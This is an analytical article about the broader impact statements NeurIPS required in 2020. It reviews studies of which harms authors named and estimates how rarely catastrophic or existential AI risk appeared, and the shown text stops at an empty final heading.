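# Catastrophic and long-term risk in NeurIPS broader impact statements

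## The 2020 requirement and the kinds of risk at issue

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS, is a yearly meeting for research on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. In 2020 its organisers required every paper to include a broader impact statement, a section on the ethical aspects of the work and its good and bad consequences for society. In 2021 they made the statement optional and gave authors a checklist (Blodgett, Diakopoulos and colleagues, 2022). The statements in about 1,900 accepted papers from 2020 are an unusual record of which harms AI researchers thought of when they were required to name some. By 2020 several well-known scientists had warned that AI might one day kill very many people or escape human control. The statements give some idea of how widely such worries had spread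 to ordinary research papers.

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and hiring committees count papers at the leading ones much as committees in biology count papers in the leading journals. A journalist called NeurIPS the field's most prestigious conference in a December 2020 report, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2020 Venue Overview* lists 9,467 submissions for that year and 1,899 acceptances, or one in five. In the blog post *My Criteria for Reviewing Papers* (2020), a researcher described the decisions as "something of a weighted dice roll". An author facing those odds has little to gain by giving a reviewer another reason for doubt. The conference has grown since then. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 21,575 valid submissions to the main track and 5,290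 acceptances, and NeurIPS (2026) has split the 2026 meeting between Sydney, Paris and Atlanta.

### The proposal to change peer review

The idea came from outside NeurIPS. In March 2018 twelve computer scientists published a proposal through the Future of Computing Academy, part of the Association for Computing Machinery, a major professional body. In *It's Time to Do Something* (2018, reissued 2021), Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues complained that computing researchers praised the benefits of their work and almost never wrote about its harms. They compared this to doctors who write up a treatment and leave out the side effects. They wanted peer reviewers, the researchers who judge a paper before a conference accepts it, to insist that authors consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", and support what they write with citations.

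Much depends on how reviewers interpret "reasonable". Hecht and colleagues wanted them to start with a generous reading, and suggested as a first test that authors should address any harm relevant to their paper that had received significant press coverage. The harms in their opening pages easily meet that test. They named lost jobs, fake audio and video that might threaten democracy, low pay for online piecework, the decline of privacy, addictive design and the spread of false information. Some of these are very large (they wrote of automation disrupting the careers of hundreds of millions of people), but the closest to mass death is the thousands of road deaths they attributed to mobile devices. A test based on news coverage suits harms that have already begun, but gives authors less reason to think about harms without precedent.

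They did not want reviewers to reject papers that would do more harm than good, but they argued that the field should judge its members on the projects they choose, as it already judges them for plagiarism. They were stricter about grant proposals, because they thought taxpayers should not fund research that hurts them. They expected some authors to paste in stock text, but thought even that would be better than saying nothing.

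Early reactions to the proposal were mixed. Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018) described a long, combative thread about it on the programmers' forum Hacker News, where one commenter objected that "Engineers are not philosophers". Jack Clark, then strategy and communications director at OpenAI, took the other side, telling Axios that researchers had to regain public trust by showing they were aware of the effects of their work.

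### What the organisers asked for

Two years later, in February 2020, the NeurIPS organisers adopted a version of the idea. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to add a section on the "potential broader impact of their work", including "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and to discuss "both positive and negative outcomes". This statement did not count towards the eight-page limit.

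The organisers justified the requirement in their announcement by saying that the field's growing influence obliged researchers to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful applications. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) quote this passage in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, but criticise the organisers for leaving the statement's precise purpose open. It could have been meant to make authors reflect, to warn policymakers or to catch unethical research, and an author would write a different text for each purpose. The organisers were also responding to specific papers. Quartz reported in June 2020 that the new standards followed several ethically dubious ones, including one on generating fake comments under news stories and another on predicting from a face whether someone would commit a crime.

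Prunkl and colleagues show that the NeurIPS rule matched none of the existing ethics rules in other sciences. University ethics boards review studies before they start and mostly consider effects on human subjects. Funders ask early about wider effects, but mainly good ones. NeurIPS authors had to cover both good and bad effects on the whole of society, after finishing the research. The closest precedent Prunkl and colleagues found was a British funder's request that nanoscientists applying for funding list any environmental, health or societal risks of their projects. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they had lacked guidance and felt unqualified for the task.

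The NeurIPS (2020) FAQ also let authors opt out of discussing broader impact by stating that it was not applicable, if their work was "very theoretical" or so general that they foresaw no particular application. The organisers supplied a sentence for theoretical papers: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". The exemption for general work is odd, because a method developed without a particular application in mind may have many, and someone worried about catastrophe would look first at general methods that make AI systems more capable.

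### Whether a statement could sink a paper

The organisers told authors in the FAQ that no paper would be rejected solely because of its broader impact section. This seems to conflict with the call for papers, where they warned that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, and gave as examples work that would "create or reinforce unfair bias" or had "a primary purpose of harm or injury".

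The review form more or less reconciles them. NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) asked reviewers separately whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work and whether the research itself raised ethical concerns. The organisers told reviewers to flag papers that raised ethical concerns, but not to let those concerns affect their scores. If the area chair, the senior researcher handling the paper, agreed with the concern, specialists would review the paper further. A paper could therefore be rejected for objectionable research, but not for a poor statement alone.

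The computer scientist Jessica Hullman noticed that a reviewer might see nothing wrong with a paper until reading about the danger in its honest impact statement, and then flag it. In *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*, Hullman (2020) wrote that the statement "could have effectively handed over the matches that started the fire". An author who knew of a risk that reviewers would probably miss was therefore slightly safer not mentioning it. Changing instructions can't have helped. In February the conference's communications chair, Michael Littman, had told VentureBeat (2020) that the statements would appear only in the final versions of papers and that ordinary reviewers would assess only technical contributions. By the time authors submitted, the organisers wanted the section in the version for review.

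The ethics review, a separate assessment by specialists, covered very few papers. The organisers appointed an ethics advisor, Iason Gabriel of DeepMind, and a pool of 22 ethics reviewers. The programme chairs, whose account Hullman quotes, sent the pool only papers that a reviewer had flagged and that had strong technical reviews. Thirteen papers qualified, about one in 730 submissions. The chairs rejected four, accepted seven on conditions, and presumably accepted the other two as they stood. Some of the seven needed a rewritten broader impact section that set out risks and remedies more clearly, and others needed changes to the research, such as removing a problematic dataset. Reviewers must have flagged more than thirteen papers, since the chairs did not forward flagged papers with weak technical reviews.

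About 9% of submissions had no impact statement. The chairs rejected none of them for that reason, but they required a statement in the final version of every accepted paper. Based on these figures, an author who wrote a thin statement ran almost no risk of rejection. A frank statement also carried little risk, but authors could not have known that when they submitted in June.

### Four kinds of risk

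"Nefarious uses" and "the consequences of failure" cover deliberate harm and accidents of any size, and "future societal consequences" sets no time limit. The rules therefore allowed authors to write about human extinction. To identify those who did, it helps to distinguish four ideas that people often confuse.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of very many deaths or the breakdown of a society. For example, the software running a continent's power grid could fail in midwinter, and engineers could need weeks to restore it. Existential risk is the possibility of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as AI systems more capable than people permanently taking control of the world. A long-term risk is a harm of any size that someone expects from later or more capable AI systems. For example, future translation software might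 put most literary translators out of work. Misuse at scale is deliberate harmful use of a technology that affects very many people, such as a government tracking an ethnic minority through face recognition on every street camera.

The first two definitions depend on how bad the outcome is, the third on when it happens, and the fourth on intent and reach. They overlap but are not interchangeable. The grid failure is a catastrophe that could happen with software already in use and without anyone intending it. The translators' loss lies in the future and is small for the world as a whole. Mass surveillance can harm millions of people without killing any of them or causing their society to collapse, while a terrorist who used an AI system to design a plague would be responsible for both misuse and catastrophe. Most catastrophes would not be existential, because the survivors could rebuild.

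The distinction between long-term and catastrophic risk matters when counting statements that mention either. A search for mentions of the distant future will find many remarks about jobs but miss those about the power grid. Deepfakes, which are fake videos generated by AI, are harder to classify because one author may be thinking of the humiliation of a single victim and another of a stolen election.

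Research on catastrophic risk had only a small place in machine learning in 2020. The organisers listed "AI Safety" in the tenth and last group of the conference's subject areas, beside fairness and privacy, though the label also covered work on ordinary failures. Some people who took the larger risks seriously had links to the new requirement. The FAQ linked to a writing guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a prominent voice on losing control of AI, helped to organise a workshop on the requirement that December and gave the closing remarks (Campbell, 2021, *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*). *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, the programme that Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues put together, has panels on harms from AI research, controversial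 applications and responsible publication, but no panel title mentions catastrophe or extinction. Researchers who studied present harms such as biased algorithms and those who studied future catastrophe formed largely separate circles, which were sometimes hostile to each other. Leading scientists and executives did not sign a public statement naming extinction from AI as a risk to reduce until 2023.

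### Early reactions

The call quickly drew notice on LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI risk is a common subject. On 24 February 2020, Ofer (2020) posted the new wording there in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. Nobody in the thread, which ran to five comments, predicted that authors would start writing about extinction. Gordon Seidoh Worley called the rule "a small win" because it signalled that at least a limited concern for safety mattered, and over time it might make safety work "more accepted as valuable". At worst, Worley thought, authors pretending to care would add "extra fluff sections" to some papers. David Kristoffersson liked the idea but expected that, without guidance, people would think of wildly different things. Another commenter invoked Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it,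 and a fourth dismissed the rule as "wokeness gone wild".

Machine learning researchers disagreed about who should do this work. Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto complained, as VentureBeat reported, that the policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues", and suggested that corporate sponsors state their own impact on society. Joe Redmon, who had helped create a widely used system for detecting objects in images, responded to the view that specialists should handle such questions by citing his own decision to give up computer vision research over its possible dangers. Deborah Raji of the AI Now Institute thought that leaving ethics to the ethicists was "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". Both sides had a point about competence. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford were sympathetic to such exercises, but warned in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination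 in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) that projecting risks and harms is "by no means trivial".

For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) circulated an anonymous online survey to researchers through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media. Fifty people replied, about three-quarters of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. The sample was small and self-selected, so the percentages are rough. Of the respondents, 56% disagreed that "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, and 44% agreed. More than three-quarters of those who had submitted believed that reviewers had not considered the statements at all. One respondent valued the rule because it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". Another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Almost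 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge whether a statement was adequate, but 43% were confident or very confident that theirs was.

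## The harms that authors named

Two research teams studied the 2020 statements. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of them closely, while Ashurst, Hine and colleagues analysed all 1,898, mostly by computer, in *AI Ethics Statements* (2022). Their results agree fairly well. Authors kept returning to a few subjects, chiefly bias, privacy and reliability, and some mentioned harms only briefly or not at all.

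### A close reading and a full count

Nanayakkara and colleagues used thematic analysis, in which readers sort passages of text into recurring themes and may then count them. They read the statements in random order and stopped when further ones produced no new themes, after reading about one in six. They recorded which areas of technology and society came up, whether authors described the consequences as good or bad, how specific and certain the authors were, and what they recommended doing about the harms.

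Since the order was random, the percentages should hold roughly for the other 1,600 statements too. A theme found in 24% of the sample probably occurred in 20 to 28% of all statements, and one found in 6% probably occurred in about 4 to 8%. The sample is less reliable for rare subjects. If one author in 200 raised a particular danger, a reader of 300 statements would see it once or twice and might file it under a broader theme. Stopping when no new themes appear is a reasonable way to learn what authors commonly discuss, but it can easily miss unusual subjects.

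Ashurst and colleagues used every paper on the conference website rather than a sample, though one of the original 1,899 was no longer there. They extracted the statements with software, added each paper's subject area and its authors' affiliations, and counted words, sentences and frequent terms. They sorted only the 361 shortest statements by hand. The drawback of covering every paper is that a count of the word "risk" doesn't show what the author thought was at risk.

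The statements record their authors' worries, and few of those authors were well placed to notice a harm that would fall mainly on Africans. Two-thirds of the papers had at least one author at a North American institution and 13% had at least one at Google, while only three papers had an author at an African institution.

### What the themes cover

The table lists eight themes and the share of the 300 statements in which Nanayakkara and colleagues found each one. A statement could have several themes, so the shares cannot be added together. The numbers of statements are calculated from the percentages.

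| Theme | Share of statements | Number out of 300 | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | 90 | Technical quality |
| Bias | 24% | 72 | Society |
| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% | 64 | Technical quality |
| Privacy | 19.3% | 58 | Society |
| Environment | 10% | 30 | Society |
| Interpretability | 10% | about 30 | Technical quality |
| Labour | 6.3% | 19 | Society |
| Media and misinformation | 6% | 18 | Society |

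Three of these are qualities that machine learning researchers want in a system even when they aren't asked about its effects on society. An efficient method needs less computing time or data, a robust one keeps working when conditions change or someone feeds it misleading input, and an interpretable one lets people see why it produced a result. The other five concern effects on people or their surroundings.

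The most common theme, efficiency, belongs to the technical group. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) found that 84% of 100 influential papers from before the requirement already praised efficiency of some kind. Only 15% of those papers valued low resource use. Efficiency more often meant that researchers could run larger models or use larger datasets with the resources they already had. An author who offered efficiency as a broader impact may therefore have been repeating the main benefit claimed in the paper. Efficiency can still matter to society, since lower computing costs might let a small clinic use a medical tool, but they might equally help a police force search more camera footage.

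Robustness is hard to classify as either technical quality or harm. The organisers had asked about the consequences of failure, and a system that fails in a hospital or a car can kill someone. Some of the 64 statements under robustness may therefore describe serious accidents, while others may only report that a method copes well with noisy data, and the percentage doesn't distinguish between them.

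Each theme also covers both benefits and harms. Privacy would include a method that lets hospitals learn from each other's patients without exchanging records, as well as one that makes it easier to identify strangers in photographs. Environment would include programs that save electricity and programs that waste it. Some of the 24% of authors who wrote about unfair treatment of groups were presumably offering a remedy, not admitting that their own work might cause it. The percentages are therefore best read as upper limits on the share that warned of harm. At most one statement in ten in the sample warned of damage to the environment, and at most one in sixteen warned about jobs.

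The low figure for labour is surprising. Hecht and colleagues named lost jobs among the harms in their 2018 proposal, and journalists had written about them for years. Automation is also a fairly direct result of much machine learning research. Either most authors did not think their own method would replace anyone, or they considered job loss a matter for economists. Bias, by contrast, was easier to mention because it was already a research topic within the field, with its own measures and methods and a literature to cite.

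### Harm to whom

A smaller study, *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, gives a better idea of how authors reasoned. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford read the statements in 35 accepted papers that were online as preprints before a workshop deadline. This was a convenience sample, and some authors may have revised their statements later. The researchers grouped what they found into worrying and encouraging tendencies, with example quotations but no counts, so their table can show that an argument occurred but not how common it was.

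Several of the worrying tendencies involve a narrow idea of who can be harmed. Some authors counted only what helped companies or governments as benefits, and only what hindered use of the technology as harms. Others took "harm" to mean only war, government or "mass disaster", a definition that may miss smaller harms, such as a person being wrongly refused a loan. A few described their work as academic and therefore free of foreseeable risks to defence or security. A search of the statements for catastrophe may therefore find authors who mention a disaster only to say that their paper has nothing to do with one.

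Some statements also treated technical progress as a social benefit. One team wrote that their method could be extended to robotics, a field that might revolutionise technology, but did not elaborate. Authors who worked on defences against adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a model, tended to treat the work as inherently good. Boyarskaya and colleagues complain that some authors used the statement as a "sales pitch", and that others set an unrelated benefit against a harm as if the two cancelled out.

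Some authors named a specific group of people who could be harmed or a specific way for things to go wrong, which most readers would find more useful than a general remark about misuse. One team warned that automating data review could hurt people who are paid to do that work through crowdsourcing sites. Another wrote that a model that misjudges its own certainty could lead to poor decisions where the stakes are high, and that users might come to rely too much on fully automated methods.

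Boyarskaya and colleagues also thought that the research literature covered too few kinds of harm. It mostly recognised two from computing systems, unfair distribution of resources or opportunities and degrading portrayal of a group, so authors who turned to it for ideas would mostly find bias. Boyarskaya and colleagues added harms that were mostly close to everyday life, such as emotional distress, loss of autonomy and harm to people who never use the system but whom it rates or ranks. They wanted authors to imagine more harms and more kinds of victim, but said little about larger disasters.

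### Length and opt-outs

Statements in the full set had a mean length of 169 words, or about seven sentences, and a median of 138 words. The NeurIPS organisers' FAQ linked to an example of 191 words, so the typical statement was somewhat shorter than the example. Authors had to cover benefits, harms and ethical aspects, which left perhaps two or three sentences for harms.

A few very long statements raise the mean. The longest, at 4,337 words, is in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and it contains more than 1% of all the words that NeurIPS authors wrote on broader impact that year. Its authors discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of them had joined the paper mainly to do that analysis. In other papers, some authors wrote only "Not applicable".

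Ashurst and colleagues classed 185 statements, or 10%, as opt-outs. They assumed that any statement longer than 60 words was an attempt, and read the shorter ones to decide. 74 of these were hard to classify. Some implied that the question did not apply and then mentioned real applications, and one conceded that a method "brings risk" without saying what the risk was. The team counted 45 of the 74 as opt-outs. Counting none of them would have made the rate about 7%, and counting all of them about 11%, so the hard cases don't much affect the result. The 60-word rule probably matters more, because a longer statement may also give only reasons for having nothing to say.

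Opting out depended heavily on subject, as four of the conference's ten subject areas show.

| Subject area | Papers | Opt-outs | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |

Theory and optimisation (the mathematics of finding the best solution to a problem) accounted for about 17% of the papers and more than 40% of the opt-outs. The organisers had more or less invited this by excusing very theoretical work. More strikingly, three-quarters of theory papers still contained some discussion. Their authors may have taken the task seriously, or worried that a blank section would annoy a reviewer.

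Among applied papers, impact statements averaged 265 words in those on health and 340 in those on language, or 223 without the GPT-3 paper. The average was 166 across 96 papers on computer vision, which deals with images and video. Ashurst and colleagues found the contrast surprising, and it is, given that face recognition and deepfakes both come from computer vision and had been in the news. Longer statements are not necessarily better, since a health researcher can spend three paragraphs on the lives a method might save, while a vision researcher can raise the danger of surveillance in one sentence.

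Broader impact statements averaged 182 words when all of a paper's authors worked in the United States and 135 when all worked in China. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that attitudes to AI ethics may differ between the two countries, but also that writing in English may be more work for authors in China.

### What the word counts can and cannot show

Ashurst and colleagues counted the words in all the statements, leaving out words such as "the" and "and". The most frequent were "learning", "work", "data", "models" and "applications". The team then picked out the 30 most frequent words related to society. "Privacy" occurred 403 times. "Bias", "biases" and "fairness" together occurred 884 times, "robust", "robustness" and "adversarial" 865 times, "safety" 202 times, "malicious" 113 times and "surveillance" 79 times. None of the 30 words refers specifically to jobs, the climate or false information,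 which fits the low counts for those subjects in the sample of 300.

If 19.3% of all authors touched on privacy, as in the sample, about 370 statements did so. The word appears 403 times, or roughly once per statement. Together, the two studies suggest that most authors who raised privacy mentioned it only briefly, but this isn't conclusive because authors can write about privacy without using the word.

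Other words are less informative because they have technical meanings in machine learning. "Risk" can mean a model's expected average error, "bias" can be a purely statistical property, and "future" often comes before "work". "Safety" might refer to road safety, the handling of medicines or the control of powerful AI. A word count doesn't distinguish these uses. It also counts occurrences rather than authors, so one long statement can outweigh dozens of short ones.

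Birhane and colleagues studied the values expressed in research papers and compared keyword searches and simple automatic classifiers with their own line-by-line reading. The automatic methods favoured values that are easy to spot and missed those that authors expressed indirectly. The same presumably applies to harms. For example, a list of frequent terms would not pick up a statement that a system might one day make decisions nobody could reverse, even though that harm would be grave.

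Ashurst and colleagues measured tone using WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They listed synonyms of "positive", "negative", "strength" and "limitation" and counted how often each group occurred, leaving out negated uses. Words for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and words for "negative" 3.6 times. Words for "strength" appeared about twice as often as words for "limitation", at 1.3 and 0.6 times per statement. One statement in five had no words from the negative list, twice the share that opted out.

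The team called this synonym count a crude proxy, and it is cruder than their one example suggests. They noted that an author who says a method could be used in healthcare probably means that as a benefit, though no word for "positive" appears. Harms can also go uncounted, since "this would let an employer read private messages" contains no obviously negative word. Machine learning researchers also often use "positive" and "negative" for examples that do or do not belong to a category. The call for papers used both words, so an author who repeated the question could be counted as naming both benefits and harms. The count also gives a slightly worse film recommendation the same weight as a death.

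The direction of the result is still believable, because people who read the statements came to a similar view. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that some authors left out negative consequences, some denied there were any, and some mentioned them briefly. Some discussed only the effects on their own technical field, not those on society. The ratio of 4.6 to 3.6 might understate or overstate the imbalance in the statements, so it should not be taken as a measure of its size.

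### When the harm would come and who should prevent it

Only 31 of the 300 statements (10.3%) mentioned when an impact would occur, and these rarely specified more than whether it would be immediate. Ashurst and colleagues found one author team that considered only whether there would be effects within about six months, and others who considered only whether their paper added any new effect to those already known.

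Nine in ten statements gave no date for the harms they named, which makes it hard to find long-term risks in them. An author who wrote that a method "could enable surveillance" may have meant next year or 2040. Hardly any authors distinguished between what a method could do at the time and what its successors might do, a distinction central to most arguments about advanced AI. Those who gave no date may well have thought about the future anyway.

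Authors have a good reason to be vague about time. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote David Collingridge, who argued in 1982 that people cannot foresee a technology's social consequences early on, when it is easy to change, and that by the time they can, change has become slow and expensive. Conference papers usually appear at that early stage, when their authors have more control over the method than anyone will have later but less idea of what people will do with it.

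Many authors treated the ethical consequences of their work as a matter for practitioners and users, not researchers, which Boyarskaya and colleagues call a persistent theme. Authors attributed possible harm to biased data, engineers' mistakes or malicious users, and seldom to the method. They often assumed that a general-purpose algorithm is neutral. Boyarskaya and colleagues counter with the example of programs that judge the mood of a text, which developers first built to sort product reviews and others later used to predict whether someone was suicidal. A developer who had thought only about product reviews would have had no reason to check how the program performed on people in distress.

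Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) measured this for the following year's conference, when the statement was optional. For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, they coded a random sample of 231 statements from 2021. In 11% of these, authors proposed a way to reduce the harm, and in 2%, or five papers, they had carried it out. In 18%, they warned that harm could follow if someone used the method outside the conditions it was made for. Some passed the responsibility to practitioners, whom they told to take care without much further advice, or to future researchers. Others observed that every paper in their subfield had the same problems. One team wrote that clustering methods raise issues of fairness and privacy, and that their own method would add no new ones.

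That last argument is often true of an individual paper, but every author in the subfield can make it, and if they all do, nobody examines the harm. The 2021 figures probably make the field look somewhat better than it was, because authors who had nothing they wanted to say could omit the statement.

### Papers written without the requirement

A study by Birhane and colleagues helps show what the requirement changed, because it covers papers written when researchers were not asked to discuss harm. They took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, choosing influential papers because these both reflect and shape what the field values. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, and graded how far the authors considered possible negative effects. Pairs of readers graded 40% of the papers independently and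 agreed well.

Of the 100 papers, 98 did not mention any possible negative effect, one mentioned the possibility and one discussed it. None of the 98 explained the omission, even though some presented methods for identifying people in images, swapping faces or generating video. Benefits to society received only a little more attention. Sixty-eight percent of the papers mentioned no social need, and only 4% argued rigorously that the work would meet one. The authors justified their research mainly by its usefulness to other researchers.

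By comparison, about 90% of authors in 2020 attempted a discussion, and 80% used at least one word from the negative list. The comparison is loose, however. Half of the earlier papers date from 2008 and 2009, when deepfakes did not exist and few people worried about biased algorithms. The earlier papers are also all highly cited, whereas the 2020 figures cover every accepted paper. And using a negative word is much easier than writing a passage that a careful reader would accept as a mention of harm. Measuring the change would require a similar reading of ordinary papers from 2019, but the difference between 2% and 80% is too big for these problems to explain all of it.

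After the organisers made the statement optional in 2021, Liu and colleagues found one in 32.9% of papers. They searched each paper and its appendix for phrases such as "societal impact", then read a dozen of the papers without a match and found no discussion that the search had missed. This share is far above the earlier level, but the organisers were still encouraging authors to discuss negative effects, so these authors were not writing unprompted either.

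The comparison mainly shows that the absence of a harm from an ordinary paper is poor evidence of what its authors believe. We can learn little from it about whether researchers' opinions changed. By 2019 many people who worked on face-swapping must have heard of deepfakes, but the influential papers on such methods didn't mention them because papers of that kind didn't discuss harms. The same convention would have kept out any mention of catastrophe. In 2020 the organisers suspended it for everyone at once, and hundreds of statements promptly mentioned bias and privacy. If statements still rarely mentioned some other harm, the old convention can't be the whole explanation.

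Larger and newer datasets have not replaced these studies. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) used a trained classifier on about 102,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024 and found that 12% had a main research question about society, with no clear trend over the decade. The share was 8% for teams of only computer scientists and engineers and 35% for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars but no natural scientists. The paper's definition includes work on healthcare and hate speech as well as fairness and safety, so the 12% measures interest in society rather than worry about harm.

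*Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) comes closer to a list of harms. It labels each ethical concern that authors raised in 1,580 ethics statements from language processing papers published in 2022 and 2023. There are 1,317 labels in all, so at least 263 of the statements, or one in six, contain no concerns.

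## How often catastrophic risk and large-scale misuse appeared

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 2020 statements mention catastrophic or existential risk. Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read 300 statements closely, report no category for either. Ashurst and colleagues, who counted words in all 1,898 statements, give no figure for "catastrophe", "existential" or "extinction". Liu and colleagues studied statements from 2021, when authors could leave the section out, so their percentages can't establish how often the 2020 statements mentioned these risks. The claim that authors rarely mentioned catastrophe is therefore an inference from what the first two papers leave out.

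Alexis Carlier, one of the four people behind the word count, was at the Future of Humanity Institute, where colleagues studied human extinction, so ignorance of the subject doesn't explain the gap. Ashurst and colleagues hoped the statements would help show which issues the field comparatively neglected, but a list of the most frequent words is poorly suited to that because neglected issues won't be on it.

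### What the missing category can support

Suppose that K of the 1,899 accepted papers had a statement that raised catastrophic risk. Nanayakkara and colleagues read their 300 statements in random order, so each of the K had a chance of 300/1899, or about 16%, of being among them, and an 84% chance of escaping. The chance that all K escaped is about

(1 − 300/1899)^K

The formula treats the draws as independent, which is slightly inaccurate because the team read no statement twice, but the error is far too small to matter here.

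| Statements raising the subject (K) | Share of all statements | Chance that 300 random statements include none |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 71% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 19 | 1% | 4% |
| 40 | 2% | 0.1% |

If the team had looked for mentions of catastrophe and found none, we could fairly conclude that fewer than about 1% of statements mentioned it, but not that none did. If ten statements in the whole conference had mentioned it, a sample of this size would miss all ten almost one time in five.

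The team did not report that catastrophic risk was absent from the statements. They reported themes, and a subject has to come up several times before a reader treats it as a theme. Media and misinformation, the smallest of the eight themes with a percentage, came up in 18 statements. A single sentence about human extinction might have been grouped under robustness or left out of the themes.

If a subject needed several mentions to count as a theme, more statements could have raised it without it becoming one. With a threshold of three mentions, the lack of a theme would be surprising (a chance of under 5%) only if at least 38 of the conference's statements, or 2%, raised the subject. With a threshold of ten, that figure rises to about 95 statements, or 5%. The threshold is unknown, and the team presumably had no fixed one.

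Catastrophe must have been much less common than bias or privacy, and was very probably less common than jobs, which came up in 6.3% of the sample. Even without its own category, it could have appeared in thirty statements. The least frequent of the 30 society-related words that Ashurst and colleagues list is "safety", with 202 uses. "Catastrophic" isn't on the list, so it presumably appeared no more than 202 times, but that limit is too high to help much. The true number of statements seems most likely to be between a handful and a few dozen.

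### Searching the statements

This gap is unusually easy to fill. Ashurst and colleagues put the text of every statement online, with each paper's title, subject area and affiliations. The statements average 169 words and total about 320,000, which would take about 21 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A full reading would be better than any word search, and a current language model could do the first pass if people checked the passages it flagged and a sample of those it didn't.

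A word search is quicker. The searcher could look for the beginnings of words, so that "catastroph" finds both "catastrophe" and "catastrophic", and should also search for "existential", "extinct", "humanity", "superintelligen", "weapon", "irreversib" and "loss of control". The searcher would then read the whole statement around each match and count each statement once, however many matches it contains. Two people should sort the matches separately and compare results. They need to distinguish authors who thought their own work might add to a danger, authors who presented their work as a remedy, and authors who mentioned disaster only to deny any connection with it. A few authors did the last of these in the preprints that Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford read.

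Finally, they should read a random sample of a few hundred statements without a match, to see what the list missed. If they read 300 and found nothing relevant, the rest could still include about 16 relevant statements, by the same calculation as before.

Reading the matches is essential because most of the obvious search terms have another meaning in machine learning. "Catastrophic forgetting" is when a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. "Extinction" is also a term in psychology for the fading of a learned response, and the 2020 conference had 69 papers on neuroscience and cognitive science. "Nuclear" may refer to the nuclear norm, a way of measuring the size of a matrix, and "alignment" to matching up two images or two languages. A search for "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) will also find "imaging" and "magic" unless it is limited to whole words.

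"Safety" is probably the most misleading of these words, because it often means the safety of self-driving cars. "Autonomous", which occurs 240 times, can describe a vehicle or a weapon. "Pandemic" is especially hard to interpret in this set because authors wrote during the first months of Covid-19, and many who used the word were presumably offering help with that disease.

The search will also miss enormous harms that authors describe in ordinary words. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) begins with the harms that follow when designers give an AI system a badly specified goal. Its examples range from a robot that breaks equipment, through recommendation systems that radicalise their users, to possible future systems that "negatively transform the world". The last example could well be a catastrophe, but its wording contains none of the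 search terms. It also appears in the introduction, and the public dataset includes the papers' impact statements but not their introductions. Someone would have to search the full papers to learn what authors worried about, rather than just what they put in the required section.

### Misuse as a passing caveat

Misuse is easier to find than catastrophic risk. Ashurst and colleagues counted "malicious" 113 times and "surveillance" 79 times. If every use came from a different statement, 6% of statements would contain "malicious" and 4% "surveillance", so at most about one in ten contained either. The real share is lower because some statements use the same word more than once. The GPT-3 paper, for example, uses "malicious" at least three times. By comparison, "privacy" occurs 403 times.

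These counts could overstate or understate how often misuse came up. Researchers who study attacks on AI systems may call anyone who feeds a system bad data "malicious", however slight the damage, and public health officials use "surveillance" to mean tracking infections. An author can also warn about deepfakes, weapons or "bad actors" without using either word. Still, the counts suggest that only a minority of statements discussed misuse, though most authors would have recognised the subject.

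Authors usually dealt with misuse briefly. The examples in Nanayakkara and colleagues' paper include fake news, deepfakes and one line on military use. Statements were typically too short for authors to do much more than name the misuse.

A passing caveat about misuse leaves out who might misuse the method, how many people they could reach, how likely they were to try, and how much the paper would help them beyond the tools they already had. A reader would want to know all of this to judge the warning. Military use might mean better supply schedules or a weapon that picks its own targets, and fake news might mean one invented story or a state's campaign to swing an election. Only the second meaning in each case would fit the definition of misuse at scale. Because a single line doesn't show which was meant, even a careful reader could not count such statements with much confidence.

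Surveillance is the partial exception, because the word itself suggests that someone is watching many people, so even a bare mention implies some scale. It is therefore probably the best candidate for the large-scale misuse that authors raised most often. But surveillance is not in itself a catastrophe, so these mentions do not add to the count of statements about catastrophe.

### The 4,337 words on GPT-3

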